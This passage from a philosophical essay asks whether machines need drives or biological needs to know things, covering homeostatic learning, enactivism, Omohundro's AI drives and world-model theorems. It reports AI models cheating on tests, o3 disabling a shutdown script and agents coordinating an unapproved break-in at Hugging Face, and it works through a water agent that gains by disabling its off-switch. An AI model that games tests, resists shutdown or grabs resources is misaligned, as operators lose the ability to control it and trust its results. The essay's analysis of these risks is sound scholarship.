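So an animal should seek the food at level 70 but avoid the same food at 95. This version gives the meal the same value at 50 as at 70, although food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let drive rise faster than distance. If drive is the square of the distance, for example, the meal is worth 800 at level 70 (900 − 100) and 1,600 at level 50 (2,500 − 900).

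They also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent, provided that the agent counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. In the simple version, the agent can get from 70 to 90 in two ways. It can eat at once, for a reward of 20. Or it can let its level fall to 10, for a reward of −60, and then eat enough to reach 90, for a reward of 80. Both routes add up to 20, so an agent that ignored timing would have no reason to avoid nearly starving. If a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, the second route adds up to −60 + 72 = 12, so the agent does better to eat at once.

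An agent of this kind also benefits from predicting what will happen to it. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an older experiment in which animals received a distinctive signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so their bodies had evidently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same because this reduced its drive. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has since extended the approach to eating over longer periods.

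An agent's need gives it a reason to learn the link between the signal and the chill, but a technician watching the thermometer could learn the same link without getting cold. Similarly, hunger changes the meal's value to the agent but not the amount of food in it, and an agent that misjudged that amount would miss its set point.

### A classifier that depends on its own answers

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed building robots with bodies to protect, which Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent lacks. People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these are. They thought an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would have to monitor its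 internal state to notice threats to its existence. Soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, could supply its body.

Man and Damasio expected these robots to have something equivalent to feelings, an idea that belongs mainly to Damasio's account of consciousness. They also expected the robots to work better in a range of environments. This expectation bears more directly on knowledge, and they later tested a version of it in software with Hartmut Neven of Google.

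In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and made its ability to learn depend on those digits. A network's learning rate sets how much each example changes its connections. If the rate is too low, the network adapts too slowly when the world changes, and if it is too high, each example changes the network too much. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the learning rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. The researchers compare this to someone who must tell coffee from beer and also has to drink one of them now and then to stay suitably alert.

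At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program did the following:

1. The network identified the current digit, which determined whether ingesting it would raise or lower the learning rate.
2. The program simulated two versions of the network, one with the changed rate and one with the present rate.
3. It trained both on the most recent images and their correct labels, and measured how many each got right.
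4. If the version with the changed rate did better, the network ingested the digit and took on that rate. Otherwise it rejected the digit.

The researchers then kept changing which label went with which shape. After one swap, every 0 counted as a nine and every 9 as a zero, so the two shapes also exchanged their effects on the learning rate. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate. With up to about ten swaps in each pass through the training images, the vulnerable network was only slightly worse. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network was barely more accurate than guessing, while the vulnerable one kept improving. A network whose learning rate drifted at random gave very erratic results.

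Man and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two simple sets of images and did not compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate automatically. The experiment does show that a network in a changing world can gain a great deal by adjusting how fast it learns.

It is much less clear that need produced the gain. Man and colleagues say that a network which misidentifies a digit may mispredict the digit's effect on it, and so has an incentive to be accurate. But in their published pseudocode, the effect depends on what the network takes the digit to be, not on what the digit is. It is as if beer woke up anyone who mistook it for coffee. Because half of the digits raise the rate and half lower it, identifying one works much like tossing a coin to decide which change to try. The simulated versions then show whether the change helps. A network that chose at random,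 with no digits to ingest, would presumably do about as well. Without a comparison to such a network, the result can't show that need improves learning.

The design also equates the network's welfare with its accuracy, since a learning rate counts as good for the network only if it leads to more right answers. But an animal can survive by fleeing from every rustle in the grass, even if it is usually wrong about the danger. The researchers also supplied the labels that determined whether the network's answers were right, so correctness did not depend on anything the network needed.

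Later work on self-regulating networks doesn't have to involve need. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), which cites the digit experiment, presents homeostasis as a way to make networks efficient and robust.

### Is a simulated need a need?

Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a critic can make the same objection to a variable labelled "energy". If a programmer changed the simulated eater's set point from 100 to 10, the meal at level 70 would be worth −20. The agent would then keep its level near 10 and come to no harm, whereas a mouse whose appetite changed in this way would starve.

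Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, develop this objection by discussing a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think it desires a drink only metaphorically, because an observer gives the inputs their meaning. They make a similar point about an imaginary robot that moves around a table without stopping or falling off. If an experimenter added the rule that it must stay on the left half, crossing to the right would count as failure only for the experimenter.

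In their view, the robot's existence doesn't depend on what it does. A living thing has to keep producing itself, as Jonas argued, but a robot that runs out of power "remains to be the same system". They therefore ask for a system that generates its own identity, in conditions where it would otherwise fall apart, and that also has Di Paolo's adaptivity. If a system has only adaptivity, the limits it keeps to are still the designer's. They say an engineer can't assemble a system that generates its own identity, but has to create conditions in which it forms itself.

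The digit network doesn't meet this demand, because a bad learning rate makes it perform poorly but doesn't destroy it. Man and colleagues share part of the worry, since they criticise the earlier practice of having a system keep some arbitrary value within a range and calling that value homeostatic.

Real organisms may not have purposes in the sense that Froese and Ziemke require. *Living systems* argues that enactivists can't justify their talk of purposes by pointing to the dynamic relationship between organisms and their environments. A bacterium really decays and a simulated cell doesn't, but if the paper is right, that difference alone doesn't give the bacterium a point of view from which decay is bad.

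### Batteries, deletion and living cells

Froese and Ziemke question whether a robot has a need just because it must find a socket before its battery runs out, since a flat battery only makes it stop until someone recharges it. They are more interested in EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest organic matter. If such a robot had to forage for the organic matter, its foraging and the microbes would depend on each other. But only the microbes are alive, and Froese and Ziemke agree with the robot's builders that the arrangement is a partnership between microbes and a machine.

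But being able to stop and start again isn't enough to show that something has no needs. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, can dry out until their metabolism has practically stopped, and revive years later when they get wet. A defender of the distinction can answer that a tardigrade built its own body and will have to maintain it again after it revives, whereas a robot never does either. That seems correct, but it means the robot has no needs because it doesn't produce itself, not because it can restart after its battery goes flat.

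Suppose an operator will delete a program if it gives too many wrong answers. Unlike the robot, the program would cease to exist. But the threat comes entirely from the operator, because the program would stay as it was if left alone, whereas an animal breaks down without food. In older simulations, a designer's program removed the agents that performed badly, but Man and colleagues say the agents themselves did not appreciate this fact.

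A threat can come from outside and still matter. If a guard threatens to shoot a prisoner who fails to solve a puzzle, the threat matters to the prisoner because he already wants to live. Deletion would likewise matter to a program if it already cared about continuing to exist, but the operator's plan to delete it can't create that concern.

Chemists can make things that may break down without anyone threatening them. In 2001 Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi described tiny bubbles of fatty acid in which one reaction produced new membrane and another destroyed it. The bubbles grew, stayed much the same or disappeared, depending on how fast the reactions ran. Froese and Ziemke treat chemical systems of this general kind as potential instances of self-production, not mere models of it. The bubbles can really fail to keep themselves going, but nobody would say that they know anything. This is consistent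 with Froese and Ziemke's view, because they claim only that self-production is necessary for having a perspective, not that it is enough.

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues in Melbourne connected living human and mouse nerve cells in a dish to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical signals indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and an irregular one after a miss, and over time they kept the ball in play for longer. They had real needs, including sugar and oxygen, but their supply didn't depend on how well they played. Whether they knew where the ball was is debatable. If they did, it is hard to see how needing sugar contributed to that knowledge. If they didn't, making their sugar depend on their score would have given them a reason to improve without making any particular response more accurate.

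### What would fragility add to knowledge?

Suppose two identical programs monitor the poisoned well through the same sensors. An operator has arranged to delete the first program, but not the second, if it makes a mistake. Neither program has any information about this arrangement. Both report arsenic on the same evidence, and both would change their report if the water changed. If the risk of ceasing to exist determined whether a program had knowledge, only the first would know what is in the well, and it would lose that knowledge as soon as the operator cancelled the arrangement.

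Froese and Ziemke can reject this example, since neither program maintains itself. In a similar example with a being that does, a doctor gives the thirsty villager a drug that makes her unable to die or fall ill. She no longer has to fear the water for her own sake, but she still knows that it contains arsenic. If she then tests the spring and finds lead, it would be odd to deny that she knows this too, although she learned it when nothing could harm her. A defender of their view may say that she could still learn only because she had once been mortal, which again makes need part of her history.

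Froese and Ziemke seem to want to explain how anything can be significant from a system's own point of view, rather than whether the system has got a fact right. They say that a system without agency doesn't know what it is doing, but they also call the problem of meaning one of "being", not of knowledge. Real fragility may well be part of the answer, because it would give a machine a reason to act that didn't come from its designer, and perhaps make some facts about the world important to it.

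Having needs of its own could also give a machine a reason to find things out. A robot that would fall apart without clean water might check its sensor more often than one that was merely told to. But a learner that can be destroyed by its mistakes can't make many. The agents at the Saudi gas plant could make as many mistakes as their training required, because it took place in a simulator.

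## Do these requirements rule out AI systems that pursue goals?

The agents at the Saudi gas plant have no biological needs, yet they steer the plant towards a goal. Some people think a machine without needs can't really have aims and so can't turn against anyone. To judge this argument, we have to separate four things that often go by the same names.

### Reward, goal, drive and need

A reward is a score that a training program uses to change a system. The program normally stops calculating the score when training ends, so a trained agent may run for years without receiving any reward.

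A trained system can pursue a goal that does not match its reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end.

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew a related distinction in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A chess robot might count its victories in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can raise the number without playing, but changing the register doesn't help if its goal is to win games.

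With drives and biological needs added, the villager and a present AI agent compare roughly like this:

| | Thirsty villager | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Relief on drinking, which makes her likelier to return to the spring | A score during training, usually absent afterwards |
| Goal | Getting safe water home | Completing the task it has received, as far as its behaviour shows |
| Drive | Thirst | Possibly tendencies left by training, such as persisting with a task |
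| Biological need | Water | None, since it doesn't produce or maintain itself |

Engineers can find the reward by reading the training program. They can test whether a system has a goal by putting obstacles in its way and seeing whether it still reaches the same result. Agents that write software often pass this test, because they try another method when the first one fails.

Drives are harder to establish. In June 2026, the research nonprofit METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

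Training may have left the model with a lasting push towards high scores, which would be something like a drive. Or the model may have inferred from its instructions on that occasion that it should aim for a high score. METR thinks the wording of prompts can affect how often models cheat. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind such behaviour and how training produced them. So present agents have received rewards and pursue goals, and may have something like drives, but they have no biological needs.

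### No will, no danger?

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, people who fear that intelligent machines will want to rule us confuse intelligence with motivation, because natural selection happened to give humans both. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019) that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct that could lead to an urge to dominate.

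With a premise added from the tradition of Jonas, the argument looks like this:

1. Machines have no drives or needs.
2. A being can have aims of its own only if it has drives or needs.
3. So machines have no aims of their own.
4. Only a being with aims of its own could act against us.
5. So machines won't act against us.

This argument is blunter than anything Pinker or LeCun wrote. They are right that high intelligence doesn't by itself create a wish to dominate. But the conclusion also needs step 4, which is doubtful. Jonas said that a torpedo serves only the purpose of the people who fired it. Yet in 1944 a torpedo fired by the American submarine *Tang* circled back and sank the submarine, though the torpedo had no aims of its own.

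That torpedo had a fault. A more worrying machine would work properly and pursue the goal its makers gave it, but by means they would have forbidden.

### Reasons to stay switched on

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) sums up the argument for self-protection with a chess example: a machine that is turned off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

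The same reasoning works for the agent that runs the village's water supply. Suppose its only goal is to keep the water clean for a year. It has a 95% chance of success if it keeps running. If someone switches it off, the villagers have a 60% chance of keeping the water clean by hand. Disabling the switch would take some effort and reduce the agent's chance to 93%, but that is still higher than 60%, so disabling it serves the goal. Getting a second pump would also serve the goal if it raised the chance from 95% to 97%, even if the pump belonged to the next village. The calculation doesn't include hunger, fear or any value placed on the agent's existence for its own sake.

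It also shows when the argument fails. If an engineer wants to replace the agent with a better one that has a 98% chance of achieving the same goal, that goal gives the agent a reason to let her. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions more unusual exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. An agent whose goal is soon complete also has little reason to stay on afterwards. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, LeCun replied that we can turn it off once it has brought the coffee. He added that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine open-ended goals without safeguards.

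Omohundro agrees that designers should build in safeguards, but he and LeCun differ about how hard this is. Omohundro expects a capable system to treat a barrier to its goal as one more problem to solve. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, summarises his view as being that, for such systems, the goal will always justify the means. But if the water agent also gave obedience to its operator a weight of 40 points, disabling the switch would be worth 93 − 40 = 53, less than the 60 it gets by allowing the shutdown. Whether a machine resists being switched off therefore depends on everything it gives weight to, and developers try to train agents to give weight to instructions.

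They don't always succeed. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems. It did this much less often when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. That looks more like an attempt to finish the task than fear of death, though the experiment can't show what caused the behaviour.

Most of Omohundro's drives aren't drives in the sense that matters for theories of knowledge. A mouse runs from a cat without working out that being dead would stop it from eating, but the water agent has to represent the switch, predict what will happen if someone uses it, and compare that with its goal. The agent tries to stay on because of this calculation, whereas Schopenhauer thought that a striving will comes first and the intellect serves it. If training repeatedly rewarded staying on, the agent could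 come to do it out of habit, without the calculation, and it would then have something closer to a drive.

### Does intelligence bring its own ends?

Omohundro argues that a system with a goal will pursue power as a means to it. The philosopher Vincent Le thinks the pursuit of power is part of intelligence itself. In *Artificial Will*, a chapter published by Urbanomic, he contrasts this view with two others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that an intelligent machine could pursue practically any goal. Reza Negarestani holds that true intelligence must be able to revise its own goals without end. Le says both refuse to build any basic drives into intelligence because they think one can't infer what ought to be from what is.

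Drawing on Nietzsche's idea of the will to power, Le argues that a system can achieve any end only through means such as thinking better, being inventive and acquiring resources. He concludes that every intelligent system has the pursuit of these means built in as fundamental drives, and that acquiring means is the true end of intelligence. In his 2024 thesis of the same name, Le says that Bostrom and Negarestani model artificial intelligence too closely on human values and ends, and that it may not pursue the ends they expect.

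The first step is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Every cook needs tools, but that doesn't make collecting them the purpose of cooking. The coffee robot needs enough battery power to reach the kitchen, but it has no reason to seek more unless more would help with the coffee. Le could answer that systems that keep gathering means will eventually outcompete those that stop. That may be true where systems compete, but then competition explains the drive, and an intelligent system without competitors might lack it.

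If Le is right, however, machines can meet the drive requirement more easily, because any AI system that pursued goals intelligently would have drives for that reason alone. Someone who agreed with Nietzsche that understanding is made of drives could not then argue that such a system understands nothing because it lacks them.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Omohundro's argument requires a system that can predict the effects of its actions. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind connect this ability with pursuing goals by showing that an agent that is good enough at reaching its goals must have learned a good deal about how its surroundings work.

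In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes some of its surroundings and makes a decision. The decision affects the agent's score but none of the other things the score depends on, and the best decision varies with the circumstances. Someone then changes the surroundings, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value or by picking at random between several such changes, and informs the agent. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

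If the regret is zero after every such change, then in almost every task of this kind the agent's decisions reveal the full causal model of whatever affects the score, including which things influence which and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions reveal an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. The errors in its probabilities are at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

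A simulated well illustrates how this works. The water agent scores 1 for closing the valve when there is toxin in the well or leaving it open when there is none, and 0 otherwise, so it should close the valve whenever toxin is more likely than not. A spill upstream contaminates the well with probability 0.2, but we don't know that. We inform the agent that the simulator will cause a spill with probability *q* and will otherwise put toxin in the well directly. The probability of toxin is then:

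0.2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.8*q*

This falls to a half when *q* is 0.625, so a perfect agent changes its decision at that value. We can work out the unknown probability from that change alone: 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2. If we repeat the test with no spill and get a different answer, we also learn that spills affect the well.

Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means having learned a causal model. They acknowledge that their assumptions are demanding, because the agent must cope with changes to every variable, but they expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the model.

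Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents that act over many steps in surroundings that stay the same. They assume that:

- the surroundings have a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one they are in;
- each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions to choose from.

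The agent can receive many different goals, each a chain of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such chains. For example, it might have to reach the pump, then close the valve, then alert an engineer. Its failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices. The theorem says that for *n* greater than 1:

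|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a true probability of 0.8, the error is at most:

| Longest chain (*n*) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

So even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle very long chains, but that model can still be badly wrong about rare events. With *n* at 101 and δ at 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be almost five times that probability.

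The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose pressing a switch closes a valve with probability 0.8. The agent must press the switch ten times, resetting the valve in between, and must first commit to the valve closing either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. An agent that always picks the more likely outcome chooses "more than 7" over "at most 7", because it has a probability of 0.68. But it chooses "at most 8" over "more than 8", because "at most 8" has a probability of 0.62. The agent's choice changes between *k* = 7 and *k* = 8, which shows that the probability of the valve closing is near 0.8.

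Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals concern only the very next state can perform perfectly without a model. It has to pick the action most likely to work, but no one can tell from its choices how likely that action is to work. They also trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the extracted model shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

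### What does "model" mean here?

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several uses, from programs that generate video to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean estimates of what each action will lead to. These differ from the representation of the current board that Li and colleagues found in the Othello network.

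It also differs from a causal model in the sense of the 2024 theorem. Suppose one lamp controls another, and the two always change at the same moment. An agent can achieve any goal concerning the lamps if it can predict what they will do after each of its actions, even if it hasn't learned which lamp controls the other. But if an electrician rewires one lamp, the agent may need to have learned this. Adapting to altered surroundings can therefore require more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same surroundings. Richens and colleagues compare this difference to Pearl's levels of causal questions.

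Both results are stronger than the 1970 theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby, who built the homeostat. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that a device that always did the same thing would count as a "model" under the 1970 theorem. The newer theorems require information someone could use to predict what will happen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

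A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the agents know anything. The theorems hold whatever the agent is made of and however it works, so they would hold for a version of Blockhead, a huge table listing the best action for every history and every goal. One could extract an accurate model of the world from that table, but most people would deny that the table knows anything. The theorems show that the agent's pattern of choices contains this information, but not that the agent uses it as a model, for example to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and they decline to make "deeper epistemological claims" about what an agent knows.

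But a critic who accepts the theorems can't also say that a system without drives must lack detailed and accurate information about the effects of its actions. In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues mention biological need only as one possible reason for competence. They suggest that an animal may acquire a model because its first mistake could kill it, so it has to get things right without practice. The theorem applies whether the competence came from a risk of death or from a training program.

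### Agents in 2026

Real agents don't meet these assumptions exactly, but they can now handle long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. This isn't the agent's working time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added a newer Anthropic model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise report that abilities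 relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

These are mostly programming tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR says that agents do worse on messier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks agents can handle in real research are much shorter than such charts suggest. The two sides disagree about how far the ability extends, but both accept that agents take many steps towards a goal.

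Agents have also pursued goals in ways nobody wanted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, during a test, coordinated a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, and some wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the group. One stalled at first, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test.

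We would not expect this from an agent with an animal's drive to survive, but Omohundro's argument allows for it. If others can reach the goal, an agent's own success matters only as far as it helps them. The evidence is limited, though, because the agents learned words like "sacrifice" from human writing, and failing a test is not the same as dying. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

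### Functional or biological?

Someone who says knowledge requires drives or concern has to explain how we could tell whether a machine has them. She might define them by what they do. A drive would be a standing tendency that directs behaviour in many situations without fresh instructions, and concern would be a set of states that register how well things are going and change what the system notices, learns and does. Some current AI agents may meet these definitions, and engineers could try to build others that do. Ma and Narayanan go further and treat survival itself as just a difficult, long-term goal. They think even an "uncaring" algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

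A follower of Jonas would object that survival is not just another of the mouse's goals, because the mouse must survive to have any. So she might define the requirement biologically, in terms of hunger or a body that produces itself. Present AI agents clearly fail that requirement, so she can deny that they know anything. But failing it doesn't imply any limit on what they can do. The calculation about the switch and the theorems about models don't involve metabolism, and a machine that fails the requirement could still plan, cheat or resist a shutdown.

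She could reject both definitions and say that felt concern matters instead. But the absence of that feeling would limit what a machine can do only if the feeling affects behaviour. If it does, she should say how, so that someone can look for the effect in machines.

Defenders of the life requirement have sometimes made predictions that can fail. Roli and colleagues predicted that algorithms couldn't discover uses for things beyond those their makers had provided for. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests that it wasn't supposed to see. That looks a good deal like finding a new use for an object, although the model may have learned similar tricks from its training text. If a prediction like this fails, its defenders can't save it by pointing out that the machine isn't alive.

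The argument that machines without will are harmless depends on both definitions. Its first premise, that machines have no drives or needs, is clearly true only in the biological sense. Its conclusion is about behaviour, so it requires machines to lack goals in the functional sense, and many machines have such goals. Even if a villager is right that the water agent doesn't know or want anything, she should still find out what it will do when someone tries to switch it off.
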